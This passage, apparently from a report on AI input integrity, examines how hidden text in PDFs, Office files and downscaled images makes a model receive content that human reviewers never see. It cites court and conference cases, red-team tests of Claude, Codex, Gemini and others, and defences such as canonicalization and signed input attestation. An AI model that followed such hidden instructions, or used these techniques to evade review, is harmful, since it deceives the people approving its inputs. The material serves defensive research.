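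When reviewers asked, the organizers told them not to penalize individual papers, but Auer suspects others may have rejected papers without asking. Auer also objects that the method treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the similar effort at ICML, says researchers there overwhelmingly supported it.

Even when investigators know who hid the text, they may not know why. After the 2025 discoveries, a professor at the Korean university KAIST called the practice unacceptable and said one paper would be withdrawn. Waseda University in Japan defended the practice as a response to reviewers who use AI, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Elliott likewise told the court that he was auditing its AI systems and that his later messages were a joke.

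The judge did not believe Elliott and treated the concealment itself as evidence of bad intent, because Elliott could have raised his concerns in visible text. That reasoning fits a party that wants a favourable ruling, but not every case, since the conference organizers also needed secrecy. The content of the hidden text is better evidence of its purpose. The ICML instruction added two phrases to a review without calling for a particular verdict, whereas Elliott's called for agreement.

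Elliott also told Koebler that the instruction could do little harm, because nobody would find it if the court used no AI, and the audit would have worked if the court did. The court used no AI and found the instruction anyway. His second case leaves out that, if the AI had followed the instruction, it would have given the judge a slanted summary before anyone discovered the audit.

### Whether the model notices

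One objection is that a capable model will notice hidden content and warn the user. In November 2026, Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, described a small test of this with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Howard's team prepared two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked identical when printed, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second PDF also had hidden text containing an ordinary sixth problem:

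*t*² − 11*t* + 24 = 0

It also contained several stranger additions, including a request for the AI system to identify itself and another involving a cryptographic signature. The team asked each assistant for a complete answer sheet without mentioning any hidden text.

Both assistants solved only the visible problems in the ordinary quiz. With the altered quiz, both also solved the hidden sixth problem, correctly answering 3 and 8. Claude noted that the problem was in the file's text but not on the printed page, and said it had included it for completeness. Codex also said that the problem was not part of the visible quiz, and that it treated notes addressed to AI as content, not instructions. Neither complied with the signature request or visibly answered the question about its identity.

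The assistants treated the hidden commands as suspicious but the hidden problem as part of the assignment. Howard is concerned that untrusted content can change what an agent treats as its task. A sixth line on an invoice could have the same effect, since it would look like any other item to pay for. The test covered one run per assistant and quiz, and the testers did not know how either product processed the PDF, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

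The warnings were still useful, because a teacher reading either answer sheet would learn that the file contained something the page did not. But a warning comes too late if the agent has already paid, and a warning in a long log may go unread. Companies could make detection more useful by having the agent stop whenever it finds a mismatch.

A model can also detect a divergence only if its input contains evidence of one. The assistants in Howard's test evidently had some way to distinguish the printed page from the extracted text, but a model that receives only the text may have nothing to compare it with.

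### Limits on actions and checks on outputs

Restricting what an agent can do is a stronger safeguard because it works whatever caused the error. If the agent cannot pay more than $500 or change a supplier's bank details, hidden text cannot make it do either. But the limits have to allow the agent's normal work, so an agent permitted to pay this supplier can still pay a false total below the limit.

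Checking the output works well when the reviewer can easily compare it with the page. A clerk who sees a proposed payment of $4,502 beside an invoice for $450 will probably stop it, and a teacher will notice six answers to a five-question quiz. Checking works less well for summaries, because finding an omission may require reading the whole document again. It works even less well for judgements, because a review score of 8 looks normal whether it reflects the paper's quality or a hidden instruction.

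The Connecticut court made a similar point about its own rules, which require people to verify what an AI tool produces. According to Berman, the judge wrote that a framework designed to catch unreliable output does not cover someone who manipulates the input. A lawyer can catch an invented case citation by looking it up, but a summary that gives one side's argument too much weight may contain no false statement to find.

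The outputs of models trained on altered data are also hard to check. In the experiment by Carlini and colleagues, the 1,000 replacement pictures were meant to change the model's answer for one chosen image. Testers could easily miss the change if their test set did not include that image.

### When the review was weak anyway

Human review often fails even when the reviewer and the model see the same content. The ICML reviewers who submitted a model's text had promised to do the work themselves, and a clerk who approves hundreds of invoices a day may barely look at each one. If the reviewer would have missed a false total printed on the page, hiding it doesn't change the result.

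The harm we attribute to divergence should be limited to the errors a reviewer would have caught if they had seen the same text as the model. Suppose a hurried clerk catches 20% of false totals that appear on the page, and a careful one catches 90%. If the false totals are only in the extracted text, both clerks catch none. Divergence therefore lets through an extra 20 false totals in every 100 with the hurried clerk, and an extra 90 with the careful one. A company with weak review should probably improve its review before it addresses divergence.

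But the objection is another reason to doubt the approval. More time, training or a second reviewer would help only with errors that reviewers can see.

### When most differences are harmless

Most divergence appears to be accidental, and much of it does no harm. When Carlini and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a copy they downloaded about nine months after its release, about 183 million images, or about 45% of the dataset, had changed. They examined a sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Hidden instructions on web pages and hidden text in academic PDFs are also rare in the surveys described above. A company that distrusted every approval because of such differences would waste much effort.

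The low rate is less reassuring when someone chooses which file to send. A fraudster needs only one invoice to get through, and 1,000 pictures among 408 million were enough to influence a model. Large numbers of harmless changes also make the few harmful ones harder to catch, because a check that rejects every difference soon becomes impractical. Accidental differences can cause losses too. An ordinary editor and ordinary software produced the contract whose struck-out penalty survived text extraction.

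The value of an approval depends on where the file came from and what the model can do with it. A clerk's approval may be enough for a plain-text email from a known supplier, read by an agent that can only draft a reply. If the agent is about to send $50,000 to a new supplier based on a PDF, the company also needs evidence that the total the clerk saw is the total the model received.

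## Canonicalization: giving reviewer and model the same form

The most direct way to get this evidence is to remove the difference before the reviewer looks at the input. *Canonicalization* does this by converting all equivalent forms of an input to one agreed form, which both the reviewer and the model then use.

### What makes a form canonical

Let *c* be the conversion, and write *x* ~ *y* when two inputs are equivalent, meaning that they differ only in ways that don't matter. A canonical form has two basic properties:

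- Equivalent inputs give the same output: if *x* ~ *y*, then *c*(*x*) = *c*(*y*).
- Repeating the conversion changes nothing: *c*(*c*(*x*)) = *c*(*x*).

A program that turned every file into a blank page would have both properties, so the output must also be equivalent to the input: *c*(*x*) ~ *x*. This prevents the conversion from merging inputs that differ in ways that matter.

The two ways of storing "café" are a simple example. If software normalizes both the supplier list and the invoice, the name has the same code points in each, and the agent's lookup finds the supplier.

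Whoever chooses the canonical form has to decide which inputs count as equivalent. Cakiroglu and colleagues found images with two marks that become identical to images with three marks after resizing. Resizing may be acceptable for describing a scene, but not for counting the marks.

Software can also implement a well-defined conversion incorrectly. Unicode requires that combining letters with their accents and then separating them again gives the same result as separating them directly. Ishida, in *Unicode normalization nfd -> nfc -> nfd is not reversible*, reported that Ruby broke this rule for text containing one rare character. Until Ruby's developers fixed the error, a reviewer's program and a model's ingestion layer could have produced different text even though both were meant to follow the same standard.

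### Convert first, then review

A system should convert the file, have the reviewer check the result, and pass exactly that result to the model. MITRE's *CWE-180*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the problem with checking before converting. In its example, a program should open only files in a folder named safe_dir. It checks that the requested path starts with "/safe_dir/" and then converts the path to its standard form. Two dots in a path mean "go up one folder", so "/safe_dir/../" passes the check and then becomes "/", the top-level folder. Converting the path first and checking the result prevents this.

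A human approval can fail in the same way. If the clerk approves a price of 450², where the raised 2 marks a footnote, and the service then applies the stronger normalization, the model receives 4502. Normalizing before the review lets the clerk see 4502 and stop the payment.

MITRE also warns against decoding an input twice, because the second pass can introduce dangerous content after the check. A company makes a similar mistake if it shows the clerk extracted text and then uploads the original PDF, because the AI service will extract the text again with its own software. The company can avoid this by sending the approved version as plain text, or by sending pictures of the pages at a size the service accepts without shrinking. The service will still add its own instructions, and its tokenizer may turn a written control marker into a reserved token.

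In 1999, while helping to draft a standard for signing XML documents, a common type of structured file, Reagle pointed out that a signature covering only a converted version stays valid even if someone changes the parts of the source that the conversion left out. A 2000 draft from the IETF/W3C working group included the rule "Only What is 'Seen' Should be Signed". Similarly, the clerk's approval covers only the converted invoice, so any hidden text in the original PDF can still reach the model if the agent can later open that file with another tool.

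### Text: normal forms and invisible characters

Two of Unicode's four normal forms are the most relevant here. NFC merges only different encodings of the same character. NFKC is stronger and also merges characters that look different but have a related meaning.

| Stored text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" followed by an accent | é | é |
| Ohm sign | Greek omega | Greek omega |
| "fi" as one joined character | Unchanged | "f" and "i" |
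| i⁹ | i⁹ | i9 |
| 2¼ | 2¼ | 21⁄4 |
| Cyrillic "а" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

NFKC turns "2¼ tonnes" into "21⁄4 tonnes", which can be read as 5.25 tonnes. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Standard Annex #15* (2025) warns that NFKC "must not be blindly applied to arbitrary text". The Consortium recommends NFC for general text and considers NFKC more suitable for restricted uses such as identifiers. The clerk's company could therefore give both the clerk and the model NFC text, and use NFKC only to compare supplier names.

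Converting text to NFC takes very little computation, because most text is already in that form and software usually only has to confirm this. According to Annex #15, all versions of Unicode since 4.1 that define every character in a text also convert it the same way, so an auditor can repeat the conversion years later and get the same result.

However, joining two normalized texts can produce one that is not normalized. If one passage ends in "a" and the next begins with a combining circumflex accent, NFC merges them into "â". A chat template joins many pieces of text, so a service that normalizes the finished prompt may change a character that the clerk approved. Cutting a text short does not cause this problem, because every part of a normalized text is also normalized.

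Neither form removes look-alike or invisible characters. Graves suggests deleting tag characters and suspicious sequences of zero-width characters before the text reaches the model, but warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage Indic scripts and emoji. Deleting the one in "Sri" in the Sinhala name for Sri Lanka changes how the word looks, and deleting the zero-width joiners from a family emoji splits it into separate people. Deleting all tag characters also causes damage, turning the Welsh flag into a plain black one. Graves recommends filters that target the patterns used to encode hidden messages.

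A filter can also replace an unexpected invisible character with a visible label, such as its code point number. This keeps the information and lets the reviewer see what the model will receive, though many labels make the text harder to read.

If software both deletes characters and normalizes, it should delete first. Suppose a zero-width space separates an "e" from its combining accent. Normalizing first leaves the two apart, and deleting the space afterwards puts them side by side without merging them. Running the program again would merge them into "é", so the output of the first run was not canonical.

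### Images: size limits and previews

Under the upload limit Trail of Bits recommends, the service rejects the clerk's photograph if it is too large, and the clerk has to make a smaller copy. This takes more work and loses the same detail, but the clerk can see what is missing before sending the copy and add a close-up of a serial number.

Alternatively, the service can show users a preview of the image the model receives, even in command-line tools and APIs. The firm does not consider a safer resizing filter a robust solution, because image-scaling attacks are not limited to the common filters. A preview works with any filter, but only if someone looks at it, so an agent that collects hundreds of pictures from the web needs an automatic check.

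Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested several automatic defences in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. Their images contained instructions that a model did not report at 512 by 512 pixels but often reported after software shrank the image to 64 by 64. They counted an attack as successful if the model recovered the text only from the smaller image.

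| Defence | Images | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five general treatments, such as blurring and JPEG compression | 100 | 68% | 67% to 69% |
| ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% |
| ScaleGuard, against an attacker who had adapted to it | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% |

The general treatments made almost no difference. ScaleGuard, the researchers' own detector, compares the 512-pixel image with nine smaller copies, made at three sizes with three filters. It rejects the image if text appears consistently in the small copies but not in the large one. It cut the attacks' success rate by more than half in both tests, but many still got through.

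ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 ordinary images in one test or the 40 in the other. These samples are small, so the true false-alarm rate could still be a few percent. The detector also processes ten views of every image, and the researchers did not measure the delay this adds.

These particular images are a threat only when they are shrunk heavily. Across four commercial models, the average success rate was 58.8% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128 by 128 and 5.6% at 336 by 336. A service that never shrinks images to thumbnail size would avoid most of this threat. It would not stop every scaling attack, since the ones by Trail of Bits worked with the resizing that commercial products used.

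### Documents: the same text or the same pictures

The easiest way to give the reviewer and the model the same document is to show the reviewer the extracted text. The clerk would then see any hidden line or altered total before the model receives it. But extracted text is often harder to check than a page, because columns lose their alignment and formatting disappears. In the contract with the struck-out penalty, a reviewer with only the text could not have told which terms applied.

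Giving the reviewer the same text as the model reduces *d* from the previous section, the share of approved inputs with a material difference, but may increase *e*, the share with a visible problem that the reviewer misses. Showing the page beside the text keeps the layout available, but the reviewer then has to compare the two.

The reviewer and the model can also receive the same incorrect text. *What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (2026) describes a study in which a model classified research papers from their extracted text. The software checked each document's identity, page continuity and text digests, but the researchers note that these checks did not verify every table, formula or reading order. If extraction drops a footer, the reviewer and the model can both miss the limit it contained.

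#### Pictures of pages

An ingestion layer can instead convert each page to an image and give that image to both the reviewer and the model. Hidden text and faulty character maps then have no effect, as with OCR. Liu and Ming consider this approach the strongest defence against mismatches in a PDF's text, provided the service applies it consistently.

Li found similar evidence for Office files in Notion, a document application that lets users choose between models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered from extracted text alone, and all five kinds of altered file misled them in every trial. Grok-4.6 also had a vision model examine the displayed document, and none of the files misled it in 50 trials. The models differ in other ways too, but GLM-5.3's results also support the explanation that checking the displayed document prevented the errors. GLM-5.3 made that check for only one kind of file,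 which was the only kind that didn't mislead it.

Gemini's web chat resisted all the one-page test files, but this protection can disappear in longer files. Liu and Ming repeated the experiment with ordinary pages added in front of each test page. The table shows how many of the 25 kinds of mismatch changed the model's answer.

| Pages in the file | Overrides | Hidden text | Reading order | Font decoding | Total |
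|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 40 or 80 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 25 |
| 120 | 3 of 3 | 11 of 11 | 1 of 3 | 6 of 8 | 21 of 25 |

Gemini probably switched to text extraction somewhere between 80 and 120 pages, most likely to save money, and it did not notify the user. A company that tested only short invoices would have concluded that the product was safe and then sent it a long contract. Claude's app has a similar limit at 100 pages, but Anthropic documents it.

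Cost gives services a strong reason to switch to text extraction, which Li estimates is about 100 times cheaper than rendering a document and having a vision model read it. Each additional page also adds another image. Models may also be less accurate with images, as GPT-5 was in the tests on industrial documents. A company that wants the model to use only images may have to upload the pages as image files, because many services also give the model text extracted from every PDF.

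#### Rebuilding the displayed text

Li's own defence, Prism, tries to combine the efficiency of text with the accuracy of the displayed page. It is needed because the altered files misled eight commercial assistants and programming agents in 64% of Li's 400 trials in October 2026.

Most of what an Office program displays follows from rules in the file format's specification. Prism applies these rules directly. It removes text that Word hides, includes footers that the document uses, and converts stored numbers to their displayed form. It also removes white text on a white page but keeps it on a coloured one. Prism takes about 0.5 milliseconds per file, compared with 63 milliseconds for markitdown, a common extractor.

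The specification leaves some things undefined, such as the reading order of text boxes on a slide. For these cases, Prism renders the document in both LibreOffice and Quick Look and has a vision model read each version. If the two readings agree, Prism uses their order. Otherwise, it marks the passage as ambiguous. This takes about 12 seconds. Around 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contain elements that may need this slower step.

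Li tested Prism's fast component on 28 new altered files. Three models gave the wrong answer all 84 times when they received ordinary extracted text, and never did so when they received Prism's version. The slower component recovered the right order on all 14 test slides that had one. On a slide with two fully overlapping boxes, the two programs disagreed and Prism reported the ambiguity.

These results come from the person who designed the attacks and the defence, and the new files used the same four mechanisms as the earlier ones. The fast component does not yet cover chart text in spreadsheets or most content in presentations. Even when two viewers agree, the reviewer's own program may display something different.

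### Checking instead of converting

Companies that cannot replace a service's ingestion layer can still check files before sending them. They can filter out suspicious content, scan for risky structures, or compare the displayed text with the extracted text.

The filters that Liu and Ming tested cover only part of the problem. OpenDataLoader, an extractor advertised as protecting against hidden prompts, removed three of the 11 kinds of hidden text: extremely small text, text with no height and text on a switched-off layer. The other eight got through, as did an altered character map and two reading-order mismatches. Kimi removed most hidden paragraphs but often missed a few hidden characters within a visible line, which can be enough to change a code or an amount.

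Liu and Ming also built a scanner that searches a PDF's internal structure for features associated with the 25 mismatches. It took less than 0.3 seconds per file on average, while rendering the pages and running OCR took more than 20 seconds. They ran it on 5,000 ordinary PDFs from the web and on the 4,722 academic papers described earlier. The table shows how many files it flagged.

| Family | Web PDFs | Academic PDFs |
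|---|---|---|
| Semantic override | 0.46% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.11% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 3.08% |
| Font decoding | 0.24% | 6.81% |

A file can appear in more than one row, so the scanner flagged at most 2.7% of the web files and 10.0% of the academic ones. The researchers recommend using it to choose files for a closer check, not to block them. If the clerk's company received 1,000 PDFs similar to the web files, scanning them would take about five minutes. Comparing the 27 or fewer flagged files, at 20 seconds each, would take up to nine more. Comparing all 1,000 would take more than five and a half hours.

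This saving depends on the scanner flagging the files that matter. Its rules detected all 25 mismatches, but the researchers had written each rule for the file that tested it. On seven samples from another toolkit, it flagged five and missed two that used metadata and invisible Unicode characters, which it was not designed to detect. A company would need a separate check for those.

Comparing displayed and extracted text can catch a mismatch without a rule for its cause. But OCR errors also produce differences, so the comparison needs some tolerance, and any tolerance will miss some real mismatches. For example, when Prism checks another extractor's output instead of replacing it, it accepts whole lines in a different order to avoid false alarms from harmless layouts. It therefore misses the slide whose extracted text reverses who indemnifies whom, if each text box is a separate line. In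 this mode, Prism flagged five of 193 ordinary files (2.6%), and several of those had real differences, such as text outside the visible part of a slide.

A check must also compare the extracted text with what the reviewer sees. In Li's budget spreadsheet, the extracted total of 1,000,000 matches the stored number but not the displayed $1,000, so a check against the stored number would miss the difference.

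Some agents perform part of this comparison on their own. In Li's tests, Claude Code and Google's Antigravity unpacked Office files and inspected their parts, and they were wrong about the altered files in 24% and 22% of trials. GitHub's Copilot CLI and OpenAI's Codex relied on ordinary extraction and were wrong in 86% and 82%. But Claude Code failed every time on the number format, and Antigravity failed every time on the missing footer, so a company cannot rely on an agent to choose the right inspection for each file.

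### Deciding what to leave out

Giving the reviewer and the model a single form always excludes something. A blind reviewer could not use page images because they omit accessibility descriptions. Page images also turn a spreadsheet's cells and formulas into a picture of a table, so the model has to read every number again from the picture. Shrinking the images may remove small print.

Using only the displayed text has similar drawbacks. Prism leaves out speaker notes, although a user who asks for a summary of a lecture may want them. It also gives the model rounded numbers where a spreadsheet displays them. An agent that adds up these numbers may get a slightly different total from Excel, which calculates with the stored values.

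An AI service vendor cannot make these decisions well for every customer because it does not know their tasks. Liu and Ming point out that fixing extractors one at a time is not a lasting solution either, because a new extractor can follow the PDF standard and still reintroduce the mismatch.

The operator is better placed to set a rule for each type of file. There is rarely a legitimate reason for an invoice to contain hidden text, so the clerk's company could reject any that does. For presentations, it could keep the speaker notes and show them to the reviewer. Displaying extra content is often better than deleting it, because the model keeps useful information and the reviewer can object to it.

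### One form, two interpretations

The same file may look different to two people. In a 2003 discussion of XML signatures, Simon pointed out that what a user sees also depends on the browser, the available fonts and the screen. He concluded that there is no practical way to connect a user's experience to the data with mathematical certainty, but that the law does not require it. An image of the page removes the dependence on fonts, though a poor screen can still hide pale grey text.

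The reviewer and the model can also interpret the same content differently. People who squint at some images can read text that a model cannot, even though the model received the same pixels. A clerk may read a visible line about skipping payment checks as an odd remark, while the model treats it as an instruction. Canonicalization cannot prevent these errors, so the company still needs to limit what the agent can do and check its output.

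Canonicalization also cannot guarantee that an outside service uses the approved form. The clerk's company can convert the invoice, review the result and send exactly that text, but it normally cannot see whether the service passed the text to the model unchanged.

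## Input attestation: proving what the model received

To close this gap, the company needs *input attestation*, which is verifiable evidence that a model received a particular input. For the invoice, the company needs to prove that this model run received the input that the reviewer approved.

Proving that the model received the invoice the clerk approved requires evidence of what the clerk approved, what the model received, and which software turned one into the other. Even if the invoice arrived intact, other parts of the model's input can change what the agent does with it, so the evidence has to cover the entire input.

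### What to fingerprint

Two parties can check that they have the same data by comparing digests (cryptographic fingerprints) of it. The company could compute a digest at three points.

| Data | What matching digests establish | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | The reviewer and the service had the same file | What the viewer displayed and what the service extracted |
| Canonical form | The reviewer and the service started from the same text or page images | How the service resized, tokenized or added to them |
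| Model input, with all metadata | The model computed on exactly this data | What the reviewer saw |

A digest of the original file is the easiest to compute, but it would not have caught any of Liu and Ming's altered PDFs, because the reviewer and the service have the same file.

The certified pairs of Cakiroglu and colleagues required a digest of the full model input. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it covers five fields.

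| Field | Size in the example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 1,024 × 1,176 | The picture's content |
| Patch grid | 1 × 3 | The picture's dimensions |
| Token numbers | 1 × 321 | The prompt |
| Mask marking which positions to use | 1 × 321 | The prompt |
| Labels separating image and text positions | 1 × 321 | The prompt |

For each array, the researchers recorded the field name, number format, byte order, shape and raw data. The shape matters because the same 12 numbers could form a 3 × 4 or a 4 × 3 grid. They then sorted the fields by name and computed a single digest. The pixel values alone take up about 4.8 megabytes, while the digest is 32 bytes long.

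To test the digest, the researchers changed one element in each field, and the digest changed every time. This shows that the digest covers the fields on their list. If a system also gave the model a high-resolution crop that was not on the list, two different inputs could have the same digest.

Even a complete digest of the model input does not prove what the reviewer saw. Suppose a reviewer approves a picture with three marks, and someone then replaces it with the two-mark picture from the same certified pair. The model-input digest stays the same because resizing makes the two pictures identical, but the original file's digest changes. A good record therefore includes all three digests and names the software that ran between them.

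### A protocol for the invoice

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, built a system that links a person's approval to an agent's action, such as a payment. A server outside the agent's control converts the requested action to a standard form and displays it on the user's phone. The phone signs the digest, and the server carries out only the stored version. The clerk's company could adapt these steps to protect an input:

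1. A conversion program turns the PDF into the company's chosen canonical form, such as page images, and stores the digests of both.
2. A display program that neither the supplier nor the agent can influence shows the clerk the stored images.
3. The clerk approves them. The clerk's phone signs the digest of the images together with an identifier for the run, an expiry time and a random number that is valid only once.
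4. The runtime, which is the software that feeds the model, recomputes the digest of the images it is about to use. It refuses to continue if the result differs from the signed digest.
5. The runtime builds the model input and issues a signed receipt. The receipt contains all three digests, the clerk's signature, and the versions of the conversion program, resizing library, chat template, tokenizer and model.

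An investigator with the stored images and the listed software can later rebuild the model input and compare its digest with the receipt.

If the company updates its PDF parser after the clerk's approval and the new version changes the canonical form, the digest changes too, and the clerk has to review the invoice again. This is safe, though annoying when the change is harmless. It is harder to catch a parser that runs after the approval, such as when an AI service extracts the text again with its own software. The canonical digest still matches, so any difference shows up only in the digest of the model input, and a reviewer has to know the expected digest to notice it.

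The protocol also catches a file swapped after approval, because the runtime finds the wrong digest and stops. If the file is swapped before it is displayed, the clerk reviews the replacement and can reject it.

A compromised display defeats the protocol. Suppose malicious software shows the clerk an invoice for $450 while the phone signs the digest of one for $4,502. The runtime receives the second invoice, finds that the digest matches and continues. The receipt records an approval that the clerk never meant to give. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge that their system has this weakness, which arises because a phone's passkey signs a value without displaying it. They used Tamarin, a program for analysing security protocols, to prove that an approval covers one exact action and works only once. The stronger claim, that the user saw that action, holds only if the display shows it accurately.

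### What you see is what you sign

Digital signatures raised this problem long before language models. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, the company's founder Peter Landrock and its technology chief Torben Pedersen coined the phrase "what you see is what you sign" in 1998. It means that the text on the signer's screen is authentic and that they can sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

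Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, object that signers never see what they sign, because they sign bits and see only one possible display of them. They propose a different requirement. Let *F*<sub>S</sub> be the processing that displays a document to the signer, and *F*<sub>V</sub> the processing that displays it to a later recipient. Then, on any computer and at any later time:

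*F*<sub>S</sub>(document) ≡ *F*<sub>V</sub>(document)

The symbol ≡ means "has the same meaning as". The two displays can look different, just as a faxed order is still valid if the copy is blurred but complete. For an AI system, we can replace the recipient's display with the ingestion layer, so the reviewed version and the model input must have the same meaning. A signature on the file cannot guarantee this.

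Signed documents have repeatedly failed to meet this requirement. Alsaid and Mitchell point out that a signature on a document with dynamic content can remain valid even when a later reader sees something different from what the signer saw. In 2019, researchers found ways to modify signed PDFs without invalidating the signature, and the makers of the affected viewers added countermeasures. Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann then presented a new class of attacks in *Shadow Attacks* that hide and replace content in signed PDFs.

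*Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) argues that signing on an ordinary computer is untrustworthy in principle, because it is extremely difficult to establish that nobody has tampered with the machine. Its method works directly only for documents in basic ASCII characters, and more elaborate formatting would need a specially defined layout language. Canonicalization involves the same compromise, since it also restricts formatting.

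European payment rules apply the principle to just two values, the amount and the payee, which fit on a phone screen in a way a 60-page contract would not. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authorizing a remote payment must be linked to both values. The payer must see them, and changing either one must invalidate the code.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit after its signers approved a transaction that their screens displayed incorrectly. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. According to The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025), Bybit's chief executive had logged on to approve what looked like a routine transfer and learned of the theft half an hour later.

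Bybit's wallet released money only after at least three people had signed. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) describes how the attackers got around this. The signers used a web page run by Safe{Wallet}, an outside provider. The attackers used a Safe developer's compromised computer to change the page's code so that it behaved normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a transfer, the code substituted a different transaction just before the signature and restored the original details afterwards. The signatures therefore authorized a command that gave the attackers control of the wallet. Fortune (2025) reports that the attackers removed their code from Safe's website two minutes after the theft.

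Accounts of what the signers saw rely partly on inference. In a statement quoted by The Block, Bybit said the attack "masked the signing interface". Rivas and colleagues assume that the web page showed the intended transfer. The signers also had hardware wallets, small devices that hold signing keys and can sometimes display what they sign. The false transaction would have looked slightly different on these devices, but they would have shown it mostly as long codes that a person cannot read. Bybit had previously made a legitimate transaction of a similar type. An expert cited by Communications of the ACM said the signers approved the transaction without verifying the full details on the device.

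The cryptography worked as designed, since the signatures were valid for the transaction that ran. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same web page. A second display is useful only if separate software produces it and a person can understand it. For the invoice, a second program could read the signed data and show the supplier's name, bank account and total on the clerk's phone.

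Rivas and colleagues also suggest an internal service that checks signed transactions against company rules before they run. The clerk's company could use such a service to hold any payment to a new bank account. Safe has since added a check that each signature matches the submitted transaction, much like step 4 of the invoice protocol.

### Approvals in current agent software

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten software packages for building and running agents. For eight approval mechanisms, they could measure whether an approval was tied to one exact action. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed. In two of the failures, the agent resumed by carrying out whatever details were in its saved state, even if someone had changed them after the approval. In five mechanisms, restoring an earlier saved state made an approved action run twice. By the researchers' reading of the software,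 none of the ten produces an approval record that an outsider could verify.

Approval prompts can also hide differences between requests. The researchers tested a feature of MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools, that lets a server ask the user a question. Payments of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical prompts, and both went through after the user accepted. Any approval display therefore has to look different when the content is different.

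In another example, an agent told to email a report to the user's boss secretly added a second recipient. Fifteen language models acting as approvers all approved the request when they saw the agent's own description, but all refused it when they saw a card generated from the actual email command. Over a wider set of attacks, the card raised the models' detection rate from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test material.

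These tests involved no people, so they do not measure how well a clerk would do. In simulations of a human approver, an agent that sent many requests still got a harmful one approved 45% to 60% of the time. A separate phone was also not measurably better than a trusted display on the agent's own computer, but that display offers no protection if an attacker controls the computer.

Even an accurate approval card has the same limits as other output checks. It can expose a false payment total but not a slanted summary, so the company still needs evidence of what the model received.

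### Evidence from the provider

A company that runs an open model on its own computers controls the runtime, so it can carry out the whole protocol. Computing the digests takes a small fraction of a second. When it uses a commercial service, the provider has to supply the evidence.

The simplest evidence of what a model received is the list of input token IDs, which vLLM already returns on request. A customer could check the list for missing clauses or unexpected lines. However, an unsigned list requires the customer to trust the provider, and it does not cover the image arrays.

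*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes extending existing model APIs so that each response carries a signed statement linking the digest of the customer's request to the digest of the output. Customers could require this statement, and a service unable to provide one would then return an error instead of an unsigned answer. Intermediaries could sign receipts for their own changes. For example, if OpenRouter replaced a PDF with OCR text, its receipt would link the digests of the original and rewritten requests.

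Guan cites an audit that found 17 unofficial intermediary services in use across 187 research papers. Nearly 46% of the tested connections failed a check of the model's identity. AEX is a prototype that Guan tested in a simulated setting. It does not rule out a hidden prompt added by the provider, nor does it prove that a particular model ran or that a declared change was correct. It could therefore prove that the service accepted the clerk's invoice, but not which tokens the model received.

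#### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, compute the program's digest and sign a report with a key that the manufacturer built in. A customer can then check which program ran on someone else's computer. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses such reports to link a model's output to its inputs. The hardware first signs a digest of each input, and later signs:

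digest(system prompt, signed inputs, signed model identity, output)

Changing an input or the model invalidates the final signature. A customer can conclude that this model produced this output from these inputs and this system prompt, without seeing other people's private inputs. Together with the clerk's signature on the same input, this is close to what the company wants to prove.

An agent needs more than one record of its input, because that input changes after every tool call. *KNOX* (2026) therefore signs a statement for every step of a run, including each model call and sub-task.

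Trusted hardware shows which software ran, but that software can still be wrong. A parser that uses a faulty character map will make the same mistake in protected hardware, and the receipt will still be valid. The protected area must also include the ingestion layer. If an ordinary server extracts the text and sends it to a protected model, the signed record won't cover the extraction.

Protected processors are commercial products, but *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes only a small feasibility test of linking such hardware to an agent's records. The researchers tied the digest of an outcome to a signed report from a security chip, which made it possible to detect if the outcome was replaced. The agent's record was synthetic, a stand-in digest represented the model, and the signature did not cover the model's individual tokens. Customers pay by the token,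 which may give them another reason to demand such evidence. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) proposes making those bills verifiable.

#### Zero-knowledge proofs and content credentials

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets someone verify the result of a computation without seeing the private data used in it. For the photograph of the crates, it could prove that a small picture was made from a larger one with a known digest by a stated resizing method. The checker would not need to see the larger picture or trust a hardware manufacturer. But producing the proof takes far more computation than resizing the picture, and the proof does not show that the model received the result. The proof would also be valid for a certified pair, where correct resizing removes the mark that the reviewer saw.

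Content credentials are more widely used but have a different purpose. The standard, from an industry group called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits, which might show which camera took the photograph and whether someone altered it. The record does not cover what an AI service later does with the file. Claude receives none of an image's metadata, so the company would have to check the credentials before uploading the photograph.

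### Identifying the parser from outside

An auditor can learn something about the ingestion layer without the provider's cooperation by submitting test files. Different extractors make different mistakes on the same page, so the extracted text in a model's response is a clue to which extractor the provider uses.

Liu and Ming combined four of their mismatches in a four-page PDF. One page tests the character map, another the reading order, and two test how an extractor handles incomplete fonts. Each of the 16 PDF systems they had studied produced a different combination of results. Two extractors may handle an incomplete font the same way, but they are less likely to give the same results on all four pages.

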